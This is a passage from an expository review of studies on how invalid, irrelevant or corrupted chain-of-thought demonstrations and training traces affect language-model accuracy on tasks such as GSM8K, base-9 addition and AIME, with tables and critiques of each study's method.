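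Each setting used a single prompt, so the results may also depend on one lucky or unlucky shuffle. PaLM, for example, scored higher on GSM8K with both components shuffled than with only the templates shuffled. The finer rankings are therefore not reliable, but the large effects are still convincing. Three of the four models lost nearly all the benefit of CoT on GSM8K when the demonstrations had no relevance, and the same three lost much of it when the templates were out of order.

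### Changing one part and keeping the answer

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, had already run a cleaner test of relevance. They divided demonstrations into symbols (such as numbers), patterns (such as equations) and text (the remaining words), and altered one at a time. Their main model, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, scored 10.1% on GSM8K with standard prompting and 27.4% with CoT.

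| Change to the GSM8K demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greek letters for numbers, in question and rationale | 25.7 |
| Decimals for whole numbers, in question and rationale | 28.2 |
| False equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4 |
| Equations removed | 21.5 |
| Only equations kept | 10.0 |
| Different people and things in the rationale | 16.6 |
| Unusual word order in the rationale | 23.2 |

Changing the people and things in the rationale turned Shawn and his toys into Teddy and his cookies, while the question stayed the same. The numbers, equations, order and final answer were still correct, but the model kept only 38% of the gain from CoT, compared with 83% when the equations were false. For this model, a mismatch with the question did more harm than a mistake in the arithmetic. The outputs showed the same imitation that Wang and colleagues observed. For example, the model might write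 about sweaters when the question was about apples.

The results for symbols help explain why irrelevant numbers were so harmful in the later study. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh changed the numbers in both the question and the rationale, and performance stayed almost the same. When Wang and colleagues changed them only in the rationale, their PaLM model's score fell from 37.0% to 21.2%. Performance seems to depend on whether the numbers in the rationale match those in the question, whatever the numbers are.

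False statements did hurt accuracy in another task, where the model had to judge whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible. Each rationale named the athlete's sport and the sport the activity belonged to. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put the wrong sport in the demonstrations, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, far below the 71.1% of standard prompting and slightly below guessing. The reasoning in that task consists entirely of facts about sports, whereas a model that knows arithmetic can ignore a false sum.

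### The number of steps

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models*, proposed the length of the rationale as another feature that matters. They had GPT-4 add steps to demonstrations without adding new information, for instance by rereading the question, summarising progress or checking the answer. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a later OpenAI model, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 64.7% to 70.1% for hand-written demonstrations and from 65.8% to 78.8% for automatically generated ones. Merging steps lowered performance to about the level without demonstrations. A single wrong step in each demonstration made little difference in arithmetic, and they concluded that length matters more than accuracy.

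Length alone can't be enough, because the rationale about Patricia's hair has as many calculations as the valid one about Leah. The added steps also had useful content, since rereading the question strengthens relevance and checking an answer may catch an error. The reported gains are somewhat inflated because Jin and colleagues used the number of steps that worked best on each dataset. Telling the model, without demonstrations, that it "must think more steps" brought it to 76.1%, so much of the benefit may come from the longer reasoning the model writes.

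They changed the numbers in the demonstration questions so that these no longer matched the rationales. In one example, Wendy uploads 66 pictures and puts 89 of them in an album, while the rationale begins with 54. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by only two to three points, which seems to contradict the importance of relevance. But GPT-3.5-turbo scored 64.1% with "Let's think step by step" alone, so the original demonstrations added almost nothing. The demonstrations also stayed on the same subject, which had been nearly enough to preserve text-davinci-003's accuracy. The result is better evidence that newer models can tolerate such mismatches than that relevance never mattered.

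### Valid and invalid rationales side by side

In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-3.5-Turbo four demonstrations per task, each with a correct explanation followed by one that had the same kinds of defect and was labelled as wrong. They adopted the division into bridging objects and language templates, and tested invalid reasoning and the four alterations that affect a single component.

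| Demonstrations | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 27.4 | 11.2 |
| Valid CoT only | 69.2 | 40.8 |
| Valid, plus invalid reasoning | 76.0 | 45.6 |
| Valid, plus incoherent objects | 79.6 | 53.6 |
| Valid, plus incoherent templates | 78.8 | 52.8 |
| Valid, plus irrelevant objects | 79.8 | 48.8 |
| Valid, plus irrelevant templates | 80.2 | 49.6 |

Chia and colleagues paired each correct explanation with a defective one. Every kind of defect helped. Invalid reasoning, which did the least harm in the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, helped least. Chia and colleagues took this as a sign that models learn from seeing mistakes to avoid. But their prompts contained twice as many explanations as ordinary prompts, and they did not test two correct explanations per question, so the extra text may account for part of the gain.

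Some of Chia and colleagues' baselines also look weak. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, their ordinary CoT prompt scored 67.2%, below standard prompting (69.3%), and their contrastive prompt scored 81.6%. Jin and colleagues got 82.3% on SVAMP with ordinary hand-written demonstrations and a later version of the model. A weak baseline does not explain the gain on GSM8K, where Chia and colleagues' baseline was higher than Jin and colleagues'.

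If the gains are real, a label can make a harmful example useful. That would fit the idea that irrelevant demonstrations do harm because the model imitates them. But Chia and colleagues never showed the model the defective rationales alone, so we can't tell from their scores whether it would have copied the defects without the label.

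## When does the finding hold, and when do faulty demonstrations do harm?

Invalid demonstrations do little harm when a model can already solve that kind of problem, but much more when it has to learn the method from the prompt. Wang and colleagues proposed this explanation, and later experiments mostly support it, though prior knowledge doesn't account for every result.

### What the models already knew

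On this account, text-davinci-002 had gained most of its ability to solve such problems in pretraining and learned little about reasoning from the demonstrations. The demonstrations mainly showed it the form its output should take, which was a series of ordered steps about the question. If so, faulty demonstrations should do little harm where the model's prior knowledge is strong and more where it is weak.

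Flan-PaLM, which had trained on such tasks and lost little under any alteration, fits well with the explanation that prior knowledge keeps losses small. For text-davinci-003, the argument is nearly circular, because Wang and colleagues infer the model's greater knowledge partly from its small losses and then use that knowledge to explain the losses. The model's score with no demonstrations would give a separate measure of its knowledge, but only a rough one, since a model can also score badly because it doesn't know what form the answer should take.

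Wang and colleagues note that if the prompt is read as asking for invalid reasoning, the model failed to understand the task. They worry that models may rely too heavily on prior knowledge and overlook unusual information in the prompt, including information that defines the task.

Wang and colleagues argue that the success of CoT on tasks like GSM8K can't establish that models learn to reason from a prompt, because the models may already have had the ability. Their result does not show that models are unable to learn this way, and they cite other work in which models did learn in context. To settle the question, they recommend tests on tasks that models know less about.

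### More tasks and later models

Critics had objected that the evidence came from a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* by using the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which excludes any task on which a language model had already beaten the average human rater. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code, with three demonstrations per task. The invalid demonstrations contained nonsensical steps but kept the correct answers. One includes the step that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, today must be 11/12/2018.

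Averaged over all the tasks, valid demonstrations did best, invalid ones did almost as well, and both beat demonstrations that gave only answers. Schaeffer and colleagues plot these averages without stating the numbers. Scores varied a great deal between tasks, so invalid reasoning may have done real harm on some of them even though the average difference was small.

Their conclusion that "completely illogical reasoning" does no significant harm is too strong. Their invalid rationale for a logical expression still explains the order of operations correctly and ends with a valid step. The rationale also opens with "Let's think step by step", and the study has no condition with that instruction alone, a baseline also missing from the study it extends. Hard tasks can also be familiar ones, and Codex's training data presumably included plenty of calendar dates and logical expressions. The experiment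 extends the finding to many more tasks, but provides little evidence about what happens when prior knowledge is weak.

While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found errors in three published sets of demonstrations that were supposed to be valid. One demonstration multiplied -61 by -3 and got 123, which was the right answer to the question but not to that multiplication. The researchers who wrote those demonstrations confirmed the errors.

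Two members of the original team tested later models as a side check in another study. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (Wang, Yue and Sun, 2023) examined whether ChatGPT would stand by a correct solution when a user argued for a wrong one. ChatGPT saw demonstrations when it wrote its first solution but not during the debate, so the researchers checked whether its ability came from the demonstrations. For GSM8K, they reused the invalid demonstrations from the earlier study. For PrOntoQA, a set of formal logic problems, they had ChatGPT write arguments for wrong answers.

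| Model | Task | Valid demonstrations | Invalid demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GSM8K | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| ChatGPT | PrOntoQA | 76.8 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 89.8 | 89.5 |

These differences are all too small to mean much. ChatGPT's drop on PrOntoQA is ten questions out of 400. That result is still useful because these demonstrations reached wrong answers, while most of the invalid arithmetic demonstrations reached correct ones.

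But these models may not have needed the demonstrations. The team did not test GPT-4 with demonstrations on PrOntoQA because the model already followed a plain instruction very well, and in Jin and colleagues' tests, demonstrations had barely improved GPT-3.5-turbo's performance on GSM8K.

### An unfamiliar kind of arithmetic

Base-9 addition is a better test of weak prior knowledge, because models have presumably seen far less of it than of ordinary addition. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8. In 86 + 57, the right-hand digits add up to 13 in ordinary notation, which is one nine and four, so the last digit is 4 and the 1 carries over. Then 8 + 5 + 1 makes 14, which is one nine and five, so the answer is 154.

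*Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* covers this task and four others in a dataset called NoRa. The researchers mainly tested GPT-3.5-turbo, with three demonstrations. They kept the question, the answer and every correct step, and inserted wrong steps among them. For example, one rationale follows 6 + 7 = 13 with 13 + 8 = 21, a sum that no later step uses. In base-9 addition, each correct rationale had eight steps, and the three levels of corruption added two, four or six wrong ones.

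| Task | No demonstrations | Sound | Few wrong steps | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2 | 46.4 | 23.2 | 10.1 | 6.0 |
| Base-11 addition | 5.5 | 23.9 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Turning commands into action codes | 8.8 | 32.7 | 29.1 | 26.1 | 22.7 |
| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 36.7 | 33.4 | 28.3 |

In base 9, two wrong steps per demonstration left 41% of the gain over no demonstrations, four left 7%, and six left none. Accuracy still fell from 61.0% with sound demonstrations to 5.0% at the highest level of corruption when the researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all randomness, so random sampling of the outputs does not explain the drop. True but irrelevant remarks, such as a list of the Earth's oceans, did less damage, and GPT-3.5 still scored 26.6% with the largest number of them.

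These rationales contain much more valid reasoning than the rewritten ones in the 2023 study, yet they did far more harm, probably because GPT-3.5 depended on them. A model that can already do ordinary arithmetic can ignore a bad demonstration and solve the problem its own way, but in base 9 the demonstrations were the main guide to the method. When they contain an error, the model has to infer which steps belong to the method. Many of the inserted sums are also correct in base 10, the arithmetic that the model has to avoid using.

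How the researchers introduced the errors may also matter. Stray sums recur throughout the rationales, which gives the model a pattern to imitate, whereas the rewritten GSM8K rationales each go wrong differently. Neither study tried the other's kind of corruption on its own task, so one can't fully separate the effect of the task from that of the method. But Jin and colleagues found that a single wrong step in each demonstration made little difference in familiar arithmetic, which suggests that the task matters a good deal.

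GPT-3.5's accuracy clearly depended on the base-9 demonstrations. It fell from 11.3% to 6.0% as the number of the most corrupted demonstrations rose from one to three, while adding sound ones raised it. Google's Gemini-Pro depended on the demonstrations even more. It scored 12.7% without any and 88.0% with three sound ones, and inserting four wrong steps into each lowered its score by 66.8 points. These results suggest that a model can learn to reason from a prompt, a possibility that the caveat in the 2023 study left open, although the examples may only have reminded Gemini of a method it had already seen.

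Two of the other tasks fit the prediction less well. In the command task, the model turns phrases such as "turn around right" into codes for actions. GPT-3.5 did badly without demonstrations, yet it kept 58% of the gain even when the demonstrations had the most wrong steps. Its trouble may have come more from not knowing the notation than from lacking the ability to do the task. When the researchers shuffled the rationales among the demonstrations, accuracy hardly changed (32.8% against 32.7%), so the examples seem to have mostly shown the model what the output should look like.

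The results on family relations are harder to dismiss. In this task, the model must shorten a chain of relations, for instance by working out that a son's sister is a daughter. GPT-3.5 had enough prior knowledge to score 40.0% unaided, and sound demonstrations added only 5.7 points. That knowledge did not protect it from faulty demonstrations, since even the lightest corruption took it below its unaided score. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh had found a similar effect with false statements about athletes' sports, so errors may be especially harmful when a rationale consists of factual statements that the model tends to treat as true.

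### One bad example among good ones

Prior knowledge is almost no help in some tasks. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, asked models to infer a hidden rule. In one task, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to identify the operation from examples such as 8 ? 6 = 14 and apply it. In the other, invented words stand for colours and objects. The models scored about as well as guessing without examples, and between 82% and 99% with four consistent ones.

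The researchers then made one example follow a different rule. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by as much as 58 in the worst case, and the harm persisted even with seven good examples and one bad one. When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one in the arithmetic task, Qwen3-4B's new answer followed the bad example's rule 81% of the time, which suggests the model was applying that rule rather than simply becoming confused. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could also detect both rules in the middle layers.

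These demonstrations contain no rationales, so the experiment tests the effect of wrong answers, not invalid reasoning. But the answers are the only evidence of the rule, so a wrong one is as misleading as a wrong step in a method. The four models were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might give more appropriate weight to the majority. By contrast, Min and colleagues could randomise sentiment labels with little loss of accuracy because, on their account, the models could already identify favourable reviews.

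### Models that no longer need examples

As models improve, more mathematical tasks are familiar to them. Cheng and colleagues tested how much the content of demonstrations still affected the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. They replaced half of the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. On GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, accuracy did not fall much in most cases. The 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced.

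This damage is much cruder than a logical error, and it also destroys the relevance and coherence that text-davinci-002's performance depended on so heavily. But the prompt still included an instruction to reason step by step, which alone was about as effective as good demonstrations. Older or weaker models, including LLaMA2-7B and the first Qwen-7B, did gain substantially from demonstrations. The authors suggest that newer models were trained on so many worked solutions that they no longer need examples in the prompt.

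Cheng and colleagues also found that part of the apparent benefit of demonstrations came from the scoring. Common evaluation software took the last number in a response as the answer, so it could miss the answers of models without demonstrations, which often put their answer in a box and then kept writing. Demonstrations taught the models to end with the answer. Once the researchers corrected the scoring, prompts without demonstrations did best on GSM8K. In this case the demonstrations set the form of the output, as the prior-knowledge explanation says, and the earlier scoring made this look like better reasoning.

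Two studies from 2025 disagree on whether even good demonstrations help reasoning models, which learn in training to write long chains of thought before they answer. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave such models problems similar to the one being asked, with worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The models sometimes treated a similar problem as the same problem and copied steps that didn't apply. GPT-4.1's score on AIME rose from 34% to 48% when the team had it first compare the two problems and extract only the useful strategy. A valid demonstration can therefore do harm if it resembles the question in wording but not in structure.

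Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, found the opposite in most cases. Five demonstrations raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 10.0% to 43.3%, but the 8-billion-parameter version's score fell from 36.7% to 23.3%.

The low starting scores may explain much of the disagreement. Without demonstrations, the models in the second study often wrote fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on MATH problems. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model instead paused to reconsider ("Wait, …") an average of 414 times per problem without demonstrations and fewer than three times with them. The demonstrations may simply have stopped the model from malfunctioning. The demonstrations also differed, since the first team used long solutions to closely matched problems.

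Neither study corrupted the demonstrations. The rule-inference experiment comes closer to testing bad examples on reasoning models, because Jiao and colleagues ran the two Qwen3 models with extended thinking switched on and found that a single bad example still misled the models.

### Faulty reasoning in training data

A demonstration influences a model only while it is in the prompt, whereas a reasoning trace in the training data changes the model's parameters and so affects its later answers to other prompts. Tolerance of errors in demonstrations therefore doesn't imply tolerance of errors in training data, but *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports a similar result for training. Dacheng Li and colleagues trained an existing Qwen2.5 model further on long reasoning traces. Using traces with wrong final answers, or with 70% of their digits corrupted, lowered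 accuracy by only 3–4 points. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more. Wang and colleagues also found that order mattered in prompts, and in both studies the models already had plenty of prior knowledge.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage by training small models from scratch. They used artificial school mathematics problems, for which a program can check every step of a solution. In one condition, they paired each problem with its correct answer but the reasoning trace of an unrelated problem. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace, but it correctly answered 82% of new problems in the difficulty range it had trained on.

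The 82% is lower than the 87.6% scored by a model trained with no traces, so training on swapped traces reduced accuracy. A model trained on valid traces scored 100.0%. The 82% also comes mainly from short problems. Accuracy was nearly perfect for up to four operations but 20% for fifteen. On problems with 20 to 23 operations it was about 17%, close to the 15% that a model would get by always answering zero.

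More surprisingly, a model trained on more mildly damaged traces did as well as the model trained on valid ones, even on the harder problems (60.1% against 58.0% at 23 operations). For these traces, the researchers scrambled the tokens in the first tenth of each trace's sentences, which made that part unreadable. The model learned to write scrambled openings too, so none of its traces passed the check. When the researchers scrambled 30% of the sentences, accuracy at 20 operations fell from 83.3% to 43.5%, still far above the 18.0% of the model trained without traces. A partly unreadable trace can evidently support useful computation, unlike a trace that belongs to another problem.

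Even the model trained only on valid traces wrote an invalid trace for 31.6% of its correct answers on problems with 23 operations. Just over half of those invalid traces had correct form and arithmetic, so the error could be found only by comparing the trace with the problem.

Validity is separate from faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning a model writes reflects how it reached its answer. A model can write sound steps that play no part in producing its answer. Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure faithfulness. Neither Li's study nor the 2023 study of invalid demonstrations tested it, and the latter checked only whether the model's own steps were sound. To test faithfulness, a researcher would have to alter the model's own reasoning, for instance by changing a step or cutting it short, and see whether the answer changes.
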